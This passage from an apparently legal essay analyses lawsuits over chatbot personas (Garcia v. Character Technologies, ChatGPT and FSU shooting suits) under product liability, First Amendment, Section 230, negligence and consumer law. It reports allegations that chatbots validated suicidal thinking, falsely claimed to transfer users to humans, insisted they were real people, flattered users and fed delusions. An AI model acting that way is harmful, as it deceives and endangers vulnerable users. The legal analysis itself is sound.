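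She held that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google was liable as a component maker, because it had contributed technology and taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical blog post, suggests that this reasoning could apply to any developer that supplies a model for someone else's product, though he says he is not a product liability expert. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) quotes Google's reply that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

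Later complaints describe almost everything the chatbot does as design. According to McGuireWoods's summary of the Shamblin suit, the parents accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to act as an unlicensed therapist, to validate suicidal thinking, and to display a message saying it was handing the conversation to a human when it was not. The false message is plainly a statement, but if ChatGPT produced it routinely, it is also a fault that engineers could find and fix. Careful drafting cannot turn every sentence the model produces into a design choice, but it does direct the court to the model's recurring behaviour.

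### Snapchat's speed filter

Plaintiffs in technology cases often rely on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. Three young men died in a high-speed car crash shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents alleged that Snap knew many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed of 100 miles per hour. A lower court dismissed the case under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that a company's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from its role as a publisher. The parents' claim did not depend on what anyone said in a message.

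*Lemmon* helps plaintiffs who object to an incentive built into software. They can argue that a chatbot gives a lonely user a reason to stay when it answers every confidence with affection and then asks another question. But the court was deciding a question about Section 230. The parents had sued for negligent design, and the court did not have to decide whether Snapchat was a product under strict liability. A chatbot's affection also consists largely of words, so it expresses much more than Snapchat's speed reading.

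### The two social media rulings

In late 2023, two judges considered very similar complaints about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and disagreed about whether the platforms were products.

In hundreds of suits brought on behalf of children, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both sides' "all or nothing" approach and examined the disputed features one by one. The case was *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs' complaints included endless feeds, late-night notifications, appearance-altering filters, weak age checks and accounts that were hard to delete. For each feature that got past the other defences, she asked whether it was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression. She compared parental controls to the locks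 on medicine bottles and let those claims continue. Section 230 barred the design-defect claims over endless feeds and recommendation algorithms.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, presents *Garcia* as an extension of this method to chatbots. The method gives clear results for age checks and session limits, which have obvious physical counterparts, but it is less helpful for warmth. The closest counterpart to a chatbot's warm manner is a warm person, such as a nurse or a bartender, who provides a service rather than a product.

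The method also works less well for chatbots than for social media. On Facebook, most of the content comes from other users and the design comes from the company, so a judge can usually tell them apart by asking who made what. That question doesn't separate a chatbot's affectionate manner from the particular sentences it writes, because the same model produces both.

A month earlier, the California state judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had held in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) that the platforms were not products, but that the plaintiffs could sue for negligence. She considered the platforms neither tangible nor analogous to tangible things. She also thought it hard to weigh a site's risks and benefits when its necessary functions are not easily defined. She found it more accurate to describe the companies' dealings with users as a course of conduct carried out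 through algorithms.

That description suits chatbots fairly well, because someone who says that ChatGPT isolated them from their friends over several months is describing conduct. If Judge Schulman adopts this approach in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, the plaintiffs will lose their strict liability claims and have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which would make the company's internal records much more important. They could still win, as the plaintiff in *K.G.M. v. Meta* did in Judge Kuhl's proceeding. But Judge Kuhl's ruling does not bind Judge Schulman, and the judge in *Neville v. Snap* has already let similar product claims go forward.

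Even for negligence, Judge Kuhl considered it critical that the plaintiffs had tied their injuries to design features. Her example of the difficulty was eating disorders, which the complaint could be read as blaming on either the platforms' design or the posts that girls saw there. Plaintiffs who persuade a court that a chatbot is a product will face a similar difficulty in proving that its design caused their injuries.

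### The mushroom book and the aeronautical chart

The most serious objection to this view comes from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the Ninth Circuit's 1991 decision about a mushroom encyclopedia. The court treated a book's paper and binding as a product but refused to extend strict liability to the ideas inside, partly because it feared that people would hesitate to share theories if they had to pay for every resulting injury regardless of fault.

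The plaintiffs had a good counterexample in aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products although they consist of information on paper. The Ninth Circuit answered that a chart is a highly technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use such a tool. It added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

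The court's remark about software helps some persona claims more than others. OpenAI does not want ChatGPT to endorse delusions, so when it does, plaintiffs can say that the tool has failed, like a chart with a mountain in the wrong place. But a companion character that declares its love is doing what the company built it to do. The remark therefore does not help a plaintiff harmed by such a romance, even though the romance may be the clearest example of a deliberately designed persona.

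*Winter* also exposes a gap in the opening argument. A publisher chooses the voice of a self-help book, tries it out on editors, prints it in millions of identical copies and uses it to sell the book. That voice has nearly every feature that makes a chatbot's persona look like a design. Sharkey's cheapest cost avoider test has the same problem, because a publisher can check a mushroom guide more cheaply than its readers can. The plaintiffs therefore need to distinguish chatbots from books, and their best argument is that a chatbot responds to the individual. It can learn that a user is lonely and adjust its next message, while a book's text is the same for every reader. Interactivity alone may not be enough, since the game in the stabbing case was also interactive, although its makers had fixed its content before anyone played it.

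### OpenAI's argument in the Florida State cases

OpenAI raised the objection in 2026, in suits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one", and that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI said in another motion that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

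There is a reasonable case for calling ChatGPT a service. Its users never receive a copy of the model. OpenAI runs it on its own computers, keeps changing it, and generates each answer for one person on one occasion, much as a consultant would. But electricity is similar, since a supplier generates it continuously and customers never hold it, and the Third Restatement allows it to count as a product. And unlike a consultant, who exercises judgement afresh for each client, ChatGPT applies the same trained model to a vast number of people. The complaint by Joshi (2026), whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the shooting, emphasises that OpenAI markets ChatGPT, sells subscriptions to it and licenses its models to businesses.

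A court could also decide that ChatGPT is both a product and a service. Garcia made this argument against Character.AI, conceding that its app had some aspects of a service. A precedent is *Newmark v. Gimbel's* (1969), in which a customer said that the lotion used for her permanent wave had injured her scalp. The Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed her to claim against the beauty salon without proving negligence, although she had gone there for a service. The argument that ChatGPT is a service is therefore weaker than the one about ideas, which would apply equally if OpenAI sold ChatGPT on a disc.

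The Florida State cases mainly concern information, so they are a poor test of whether a persona can be a product. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions about timing, location and weapons. Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, argues that the answers were neutral and the questions did not obviously reveal a murderous purpose. Joshi's complaint, which Brown quotes, alleges that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" or that OpenAI never properly designed it to recognise the threat, but a chatbot with no personality could have the same fault.

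These cases include some evidence about persona. CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence* reports that the gunman's prompts indicate he also used ChatGPT to validate or justify his violent thoughts. Another plaintiff, Mall (2026), alleges that ChatGPT "actively assisted and encouraged" the shooting. OpenAI's point about factual information is a good answer to the complaint that ChatGPT assisted him, but it does not address the complaint that ChatGPT encouraged him.

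The wording of the court's decision will therefore matter to the plaintiffs in California, although it would not bind a judge there. If the court rules only that OpenAI is not liable for facts that a criminal misused, people who complain of flattery or romance can argue that their cases are different. If it rules that ChatGPT is not a product, OpenAI will cite the decision against every strict liability claim it faces, including those about persona.

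## The view that personality is protected speech

Even if a court decides that ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs could still lose. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, observes that books and films are products too, and the First Amendment protects the ideas in them anyway. If a persona is speech, the Constitution limits what a court can do about it, whatever state product law provides. Character Technologies put this argument first when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, as Calvert (2025) explains in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*

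The First Amendment restrains the government, and Megan Garcia is a private citizen, but the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that the amendment can also limit damages in private lawsuits. An Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to a city commissioner over a newspaper advertisement that contained mistakes about how the police had treated civil rights protesters. The Court threw out the award, reasoning that a state exercises its power when its courts apply a rule of law, even in a suit between private parties, and that fear of damages can silence a newspaper more effectively than fear of prosecution.

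*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) applied the principle to emotional harm. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine who died in Iraq. A jury awarded his father millions of dollars for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a tort that applies to everyone and is not specific to speech. The Court held that he could not collect the money, partly because a jury might use such a flexible tort to punish an unpopular message. But the Court also stressed that the signs addressed public issues, and said that speech on purely private matters gets less protection. A chatbot telling a lonely boy that it loves him is much closer to private speech than to public debate.

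### Whose speech it would be

Nobody in these cases claims that a chatbot has rights of its own. Judge Conway remarked in a footnote that Character.AI is not a person. A federal appeals court had used almost the same words in 1983 about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners collected money from passers-by in Augusta, Georgia. Bomboy's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (2025) reports that Blackie had already come up in the arguments over her decision. FIRE, a free speech organisation, replied in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the rights at stake belong to the developer and the user.

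In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Volokh and Lemley and the computer scientist Henderson were inclined to think that AI output should be protected as speech. They based this partly on the rights of its creators, but more on the rights of users to hear what a program produces and to express themselves with it.

Barthold, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, asks readers who dislike AI companies to think about their own rights instead of the companies'. He relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people tell the post office they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. He warns that a government that controls AI output could keep chatbots from discussing immigration enforcement or slavery.

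The defendants in *Garcia* also relied on users' right to receive speech, which let the court avoid asking who was speaking. Goldman thinks they gave up some of their strongest arguments by doing this. He is uncomfortable with celebrating a right to receive messages when the recipient was allegedly addicted to them and harmed himself.

*Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), by the digital rights groups CDT and EFF, makes the case for developers as well. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, answered a mention of "my mother" by asking about other family members, and a mention of "my father" by asking about the father himself. Weizenbaum could not foresee every conversation, but his rules expressed assumptions about families. Developers now make similar choices when they pick training text, tell raters what to reward and write system prompts. CDT and EFF compare them to cable companies, whose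 choice of channels counts as speech even though they do not control every word on air. Users also help to write the conversation, as when a distraught *Star Trek* fan asks a chatbot for comfort from Commander Spock. CDT and EFF took no position on who should win *Garcia*.

### Whether tone is content

Plaintiffs say they object to a chatbot's manner and not its ideas. The Supreme Court has been sceptical of that distinction. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), it overturned the conviction of a man who wore a jacket with an expletive about the military draft in a Los Angeles courthouse. Although he could have expressed the same opinion politely, the Court reasoned that people often choose words for their emotional force as much as their literal meaning, and that a state which forbids particular words risks suppressing ideas.

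Suppose a student tells two chatbots that she has failed an exam. The first says that it is sorry and that a single bad result rarely decides a career. The second lists the chapters she should revise. A court that penalised the first reply for its warmth would be penalising two statements, one of them an opinion about careers.

A federal judge in Illinois accepted a version of this argument in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), which concerned allegedly addictive games, including Roblox. The plaintiffs said the companies could have fixed the defective features without changing any content. As FIRE recounts, the judge compared their reasoning to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers on the grounds that moving a chapter heading does not affect a book's content.

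This is a serious problem for Judge Conway's distinction between an app and the expressions within it, at least where she counted human mannerisms as part of the app, because a mannerism such as "Uhm" is itself a word. The argument is much weaker against a missing age check, which expresses very little. Goldman would protect the choice to omit one as well, and wrote in May 2025 that the First Amendment prohibits mandatory age checks online. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

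### Songs, films and games blamed for deaths

For decades, American courts have refused to hold artists and publishers liable when someone kills or dies after encountering their work. Character Technologies told Judge Conway that *Garcia* differed from those cases only in that some of the speech involved AI, according to Maginative's *Character.AI Claims First Amendment Protects AI Chatbot Speech in Teen Suicide Case* (2025).

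The closest precedent is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988). John McCollum, who was 19, died by suicide after listening to records by Ozzy Osbourne, and his parents sued Osbourne and the record company. The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of their suit, holding that the First Amendment protected the songs because they were not incitement, meaning speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The same court had required incitement in *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), a suit over an assault that allegedly imitated a scene in a television film. Both decisions bind Judge Schulman where they apply.

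In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents sued the makers of video games, a film and several websites after a 14-year-old shot and killed three students at a Kentucky school. The federal appeals court ruled against them mainly on ordinary tort grounds, because the companies could not have foreseen the shooting. It treated the First Amendment as another reason not to extend tort law. A chatbot company may find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen a harm, because users tell its chatbot what they are thinking.

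In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that prohibited the sale of violent video games to minors. It held that games communicate ideas, that interactive stories are nothing new, and that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. FIRE applies this reasoning to the Daenerys character in *Garcia*, arguing that few people would deny Sewell Setzer was receiving speech if he had read a choose-your-own-adventure story based on *Game of Thrones* or talked to an actor in costume.

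*McCollum* also contains the plaintiffs' best answer. The court pointed out that Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and was not urging particular listeners to act in real time. This distinguished the case from *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a roaming disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him killed another driver by forcing his car off the road. The Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defence. A chatbot that answers one boy's messages as he writes them resembles the radio contest more than the record, although nobody at a chatbot company chose the particular messages in the way that the station planned its contest.

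### What Judge Conway decided about speech

In May 2025, Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' First Amendment rights, as the Free Speech Center reports. But she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the defendants had shown that the app resembled protected media such as video games, but had not explained how. Courthouse News overstated the second ruling as a holding that large language models are not speech. The company could have made the argument again with evidence if the parties had not settled.

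Critics objected to the judge's statement that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Goldman answers that stringing words together is the definition of speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling unfortunate. FIRE argues that people have sued AI developers for defamation over false outputs, and output that is not speech cannot defame anyone. This is a good reason to call the output speech, but speakers pay damages for defamation, so the example does not support complete immunity.

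Judge Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett thought a company expresses itself when people decide what to remove and build an algorithm to carry out the decision. She was less sure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relies on the tool to determine what is hateful. FIRE objects that Barrett wrote only for herself and left the question open, and that developers train a model to make such judgements the way they want.

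Barrett also wondered whether the First Amendment protects a feed that automatically shows each user whatever the algorithm predicts the user will like, an example more useful for thinking about flattery. The majority in *Moody* likewise left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected. A model that learned to flatter because raters preferred flattery is similar, since it gives people what they seem to want and nobody chose the message. OpenAI would find it hard to present sycophancy as its editorial view, because it instructs its models in its own Model Spec not to be sycophantic.

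The same issues are before another federal court in the Florida State University cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Vandana Joshi has asked the court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (2026) reports that courts had given no definitive guidance as of July 2026.

### Whether anyone means what a chatbot says

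In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), law professor Peter Salib goes further than Judge Conway, arguing that speech needs a person who means to communicate something. Developers build a model that can produce almost any message, and they do not know what it will write next, so he concludes that no one with First Amendment rights is communicating when the model writes a particular sentence. TLPC (2025), a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a related argument in a brief in *Garcia*, comparing AI output to works that cannot be copyrighted because no human created them.

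Garcia's lawyers used this reasoning against the users' rights argument. They argued that a listener's right depends on a human speaker, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The defendants replied that listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source", according to MLex's *Character.ai, Google files replies to dismiss US case over teen suicide* (2025). *Lamont* gives the defendants some support, because the Court protected the Americans who received the propaganda without asking whether its foreign authors had rights. But those authors were people who meant what they wrote.

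Salib's argument is more convincing for a chatbot's individual sentences than for its persona. A company that writes down that its chatbot should be warm and playful, then trains the model until it is, has communicated something about how a machine should treat people. Emails showing that a company carefully crafted a romantic companion would therefore support both the plaintiff's claim that the romance is a design and the company's claim that it is expression. Plaintiffs have an easier time on the speech question with accidental traits, such as excessive agreement, which can still be design defects.

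### When speakers have to pay anyway

Plaintiffs can win even if chatbot output is speech, because speakers can be liable for fraud, defamation and broken promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), a Minnesota campaign worker named Dan Cohen gave reporters damaging court records about an opponent in return for a promise of confidentiality. Two newspapers printed his name, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar him from recovering damages, because the law on promises applies to everyone and affects the press only incidentally.

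Product liability applies to everyone, as did the law enforced against the newspapers in *Cohen v. Cowles*. But the newspapers had voluntarily made a promise, and the state was only holding them to it. In *Snyder*, a tort that also applied to everyone did not overcome the First Amendment, because the picketers' message had caused the distress. A claim over a chatbot's affection looks more like *Snyder* in this respect. *Cohen* would help a parent more if the company had promised a companion suitable for children and supplied something else.

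*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) allowed liability for speech that helps someone commit a crime. A man had murdered three people in Maryland after consulting a manual for contract killers, and a federal appeals court let the victims' families' suit against the manual's publisher proceed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to assist murderers, and AI companies are unlikely to concede anything similar. *Rice* would also help a plaintiff more in a case about a chatbot that supplied instructions than in one about a chatbot that was too affectionate.

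Two criminal cases about encouraging suicide are closer to the persona claims. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts rejected the First Amendment defence of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend by text and telephone to go through with suicide, and upheld her manslaughter conviction. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), however, the Supreme Court of Minnesota struck down a ban on encouraging suicide while upholding a ban on assisting it. That decision could hurt the families in the ChatGPT cases who rely on California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide. *Carter* helps them more, since it concerned sustained pressure on one vulnerable person. But the defendant in *Carter* knew whom she was talking to and what she wanted him to do. Plaintiffs will have to persuade a court to accept less from a company, such as knowledge that its model sometimes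 encourages suicide.

Fault matters in civil cases as well. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from holding publishers liable for defamation unless the publishers were at fault. By analogy, a court that treats a persona as speech might reject the plaintiffs' strict liability claims and let their negligence claims proceed.

### The Supreme Court on talk therapy

In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, the most important recent case on help that consists entirely of words. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged a Colorado law against conversion therapy for minors, meaning treatment intended to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court held that a law that regulates talk therapy according to the counsellor's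 viewpoint must satisfy strict scrutiny, so the state has to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The vote was 8–1 (Den Haese, *The First Amendment in Therapy*).

No court or scholar appears to have applied *Chiles* to a chatbot yet. The trade group NetChoice comes closest in *SCOTUS to Colorado*, which takes the case to mean that governments cannot restrict online speech by calling it "conduct". Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) also expects the decision to reach beyond conversion therapy, though its examples come from medical regulation.

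*Chiles* could weaken the case of plaintiffs who follow Judge Kuhl's approach in the social media cases and describe months of conversation as a course of conduct. If a therapist's talk remains speech, a company can say the same of a chatbot playing a therapist. But Colorado's law favoured one side of a disputed question, whereas a jury that finds ChatGPT too ready to agree with delusions is not obviously taking a side in any public controversy. And in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court treated traditional malpractice suits as regulation of professional conduct that affects speech only incidentally, so a counsellor who encouraged a client's psychosis could still expect to be sued. It would be strange if the Constitution gave a chatbot company more freedom than that counsellor because the company had no licence.

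### Three possible remedies

The strength of the speech defence seems to depend on what a verdict would make the company change. Garcia also sought a court order that would have altered how the characters interact with users, and Calvert reports that the company cited the request to argue that its users would lose access to speech.

A ban on romantic role-play with minors would be easiest to defend if it covered only sexual role-play. States may keep sexual material from minors, even if adults have a right to see it, when it is obscene by the standards for minors. California already requires chatbot operators to take steps to limit sexually explicit content shown to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

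A ban on romance would cover much more than sex. The Daenerys character's request that Sewell stay faithful to her was not sexually explicit, and a publisher could print it in a novel for teenagers. Under *Brown*, a state cannot prohibit the line just because it thinks the idea is bad for children. A state also cannot prohibit it just because the chatbot is a commercial product, since the games in *Brown* were commercial too. The better argument for a ban is that the character was addressing a particular boy and asking him for a promise. Parents would want to stop an adult stranger who did that, even if he was quoting a novel. A court could still apply strict scrutiny, and then the plaintiffs would need better evidence of harm than California had in *Brown*, where the Supreme Court found that the studies showed correlation but not causation.

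A duty to flatter less is the hardest remedy to defend, because a jury would have to decide how often a chatbot may agree, and could do so only by reading what the chatbot said. A novelist who is told that her dull draft is wonderful has received an opinion, and she may have wanted it. The company may have no message of its own to protect, but that does not remove her right to receive one.

A narrower duty, such as reasonable care not to reinforce delusions in a user who shows clear signs of psychosis, would have a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge. It is closer to the duty of a professional and would not apply to novelists. But the court would have to say which beliefs the chatbot must not endorse, which makes the rule more dependent on content. A company might comply by having the chatbot suggest medical help and stop discussing the belief, without making it colder towards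 other users.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising, the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if this prevents deception and is not too burdensome. A permanent label above the chat saying that the character is an AI would probably qualify. Requiring the character to interrupt the story to say so would be more intrusive. Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people, and Goldman replies that such lines are editorial content, not marketing. A false line within a story need not deceive anyone, just as an actor who claims to be the Prince of Denmark does not deceive the audience. But a child who stops playing and sincerely asks whether the character is a real person needs a true answer, and a company would struggle to explain what expression it loses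 by giving one.

The disclosure duty is the least vulnerable of the three, but it may also be the least effective. If Google's account of *Gavalas* is right, Gemini made disclosures and they did not end the delusion.

### Section 230 and characters that users write

Section 230 covers only information "provided by another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If a person posts a lie on Facebook, that person is the provider. OpenAI is probably responsible at least in part for a sentence ChatGPT writes, because it built and ran the system that composed it. The company could answer that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to the user's prompt, but novelists also learn from other writers, and their sentences are still their own. During the argument in *Gonzalez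 v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not protect an AI that generates poetry or polemics, but remarks at oral argument are not binding.

The defence is also hard to reconcile with a developer's First Amendment claim, because the developer would have to call the output somebody else's information for the defence and its own expression for the First Amendment claim. It could avoid this contradiction by relying on users' right to receive speech instead.

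Reports conflict about whether Character Technologies used Section 230 in *Garcia*. Its motion to dismiss seems not to have relied on the statute. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, lists the motion's core arguments as the First Amendment and state tort law, and Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide* reports that the motion did not explicitly cite Section 230. The company could have pleaded the defence later, in its answer to the complaint, but no ruling in the case appears to have addressed it. Rinkerman notes that Joshi's lawyers tried to refute a Section 230 defence in advance in their complaint against OpenAI.

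Social media companies have a much better claim to Section 230 protection, and even they have had trouble in California. Section 230 was one of their main arguments against the complaint before Judge Kuhl, according to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), but the negligence claims survived. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that the companies lost on this point again in November 2025, when the judge sent three cases to trial.

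Characters that users write are more complicated. Suppose a Character.AI user writes the description and opening greeting for a jealous girlfriend character and publishes her for others. A teenager then exchanges thousands of messages with her. If his parents sue because the company failed to remove the description or greeting, they are treating it as the publisher of another user's words, and Section 230 may well protect it. Section 230 may not protect the company if they sue over the later messages, because its own model wrote them.

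The company would reply that the model was only following the creator's instructions. Courts would probably look to *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses protection when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. If the creator wrote instructions to encourage self-harm and the model followed them, the company could blame the creator for much of the harm. The company's case would be weaker if the creator had asked only for a jealous character and the model itself began discouraging the boy from seeing his friends.

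## The view that other law fits better

Some people accept that a company can do wrong by giving its chatbot a manipulative persona, but doubt that the law of design defects should cover it. A court applying that law must first decide whether a chatbot is a product, then judge its manner by tests that courts developed for loaders and power tools. In the California social media cases, Judge Kuhl rejected the product claims and let the negligence claims proceed. State attorneys general have relied mainly on consumer protection law, and legislators have written new rules. Many plaintiffs plead several of these theories at once, so the disagreement is mostly about which should decide the case.

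### Negligence

People can be negligent without selling a product. Doctors, landlords and bus companies owe others reasonable care, and since 1872 section 1714 of California's Civil Code has made everyone responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. Someone who sues OpenAI for negligence may therefore be able to avoid the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

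Negligence also seems fairer when a harmful trait was an accident. Suppose two companies each release a model that endorses users' delusions. At the first, testers reported the problem and managers released the model anyway. The second ran sensible tests that missed the problem, and withdrew the model as soon as complaints arrived. Strict liability could make both companies pay the same damages, while a jury applying negligence would probably find only the first liable. Justice Traynor's point about who can best bear the cost is a good reply, because the second company's users are hurt just as badly.

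In August 2026 the Supreme Court of California made negligence less useful to people injured by products. The case concerned two HIV drugs made by Gilead Sciences, TDF and TAF. People who had taken TDF said it had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that TDF was not defective, but said Gilead had known TAF was safer and had paused its development from 2004 to 2010 to profit from TDF until TDF's patent was about to expire. Gilead denied knowing that TAF was safer, and its only early comparison of the drugs in patients had lasted two weeks and involved 30 people. A lower appeals court had let the negligence claim go forward without a defect.

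The Supreme Court reversed. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban (2026) wrote for the majority that a drug manufacturer owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care in deciding whether and when to sell an allegedly safer one. He expressed "substantial doubt" that drug makers owe any general duty about such decisions beyond selling products without defects, but left the question open. Chief Justice Guerrero would have settled it, because she thought precedent already required a defect in every negligence claim against a manufacturer over its product. Three justices in the majority added that they had assumed a wider duty only for the sake of argument. *No Duty to Innovate* (2026), a defence-side commentary from Reed Smith, concedes that "substantial doubt" may not be a definitive holding but advises lower courts to heed it.

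*Gilead* would probably defeat a plaintiff who conceded that GPT-4o was reasonably safe and complained only that OpenAI had been slow to release a less flattering model. The families in the coordinated ChatGPT cases instead say GPT-4o was itself defective, and Groban did not change the law on ordinary claims of negligent design, including those that rely on a better alternative design. But if ChatGPT is a product, the families' negligence claims require proof of a defect as well as carelessness. Negligence would then be harder to prove than strict liability, and the court would still have to decide when a personality is defective.

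If ChatGPT is a service, the defect requirement may not apply, because it comes from cases about manufacturers and their products. OpenAI could defeat the strict liability claims by calling ChatGPT a "software-based service", but this would also weaken its best reason for invoking *Gilead* against the negligence claims. OpenAI could still argue that the court's main worry, that juries would use hindsight to second-guess complicated development decisions, applies to services too.

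OpenAI could also ask for an exception to the general duty of care. California courts decide whether to grant one using the factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), which include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy that conduct was, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. In *Gilead* the connection was remote, because patients could have avoided injury only if later trials had succeeded, regulators had approved TAF and doctors had prescribed it. ChatGPT's messages, by contrast, reach the reader directly. But Groban refused to treat the pursuit of profit as blameworthy enough, since nearly every business pursues it. Allegations that OpenAI wanted more engagement may therefore do little to establish a duty, though they could still help to show that the company breached one.

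The persona allegations are especially useful in negligence when the victim never used the chatbot. A person usually has no duty to protect a stranger from somebody else without a special relationship, such as the one between a psychotherapist and a patient in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), but a person who creates or worsens a risk does have a duty. If ChatGPT had only failed to report Stein-Erik Soelberg's suspicions about his mother, her estate would probably need to show a special relationship. But the estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged those suspicions, which would count as creating a risk.

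The main weakness of negligence is that there is no settled standard of care for a persona. A surgeon can call other surgeons to testify about normal practice, but developers have no shared norm for how often a chatbot should disagree with a lonely user. Jurors would have to rely on competitors' practices, the company's own written policies and any warnings from its staff. A verdict based on what one company knew at the time would also give other developers little guidance on how to train their models.

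### Consumer protection law

Every American state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can enforce it without waiting for an injured person to sue. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned a dozen AI companies, including OpenAI, about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), internal documents showed that Meta had authorised its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". Kentucky later sued Character Technologies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template for other states.

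On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman and contains ten counts. Four rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which covers "any good or service", so they do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a good or a service. The others include negligence, public nuisance and strict liability for a design defect, so Florida also relies on product law.

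Florida alleges that OpenAI uses ChatGPT's personality to make money, because flattery and imitated empathy draw people into longer conversations, which supply training data and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence of manipulation, because "yes" may have been the right answer to many of the questions. Stronger evidence comes from a former OpenAI safety researcher, whose analysis found that ChatGPT flattered Allan Brooks in 91% of their exchanges while he developed a worthless mathematical theory. Florida adds that ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to work the theory out fully, and that he bought one immediately. This allegation is close to an ordinary consumer complaint that a false statement led someone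 to buy something.

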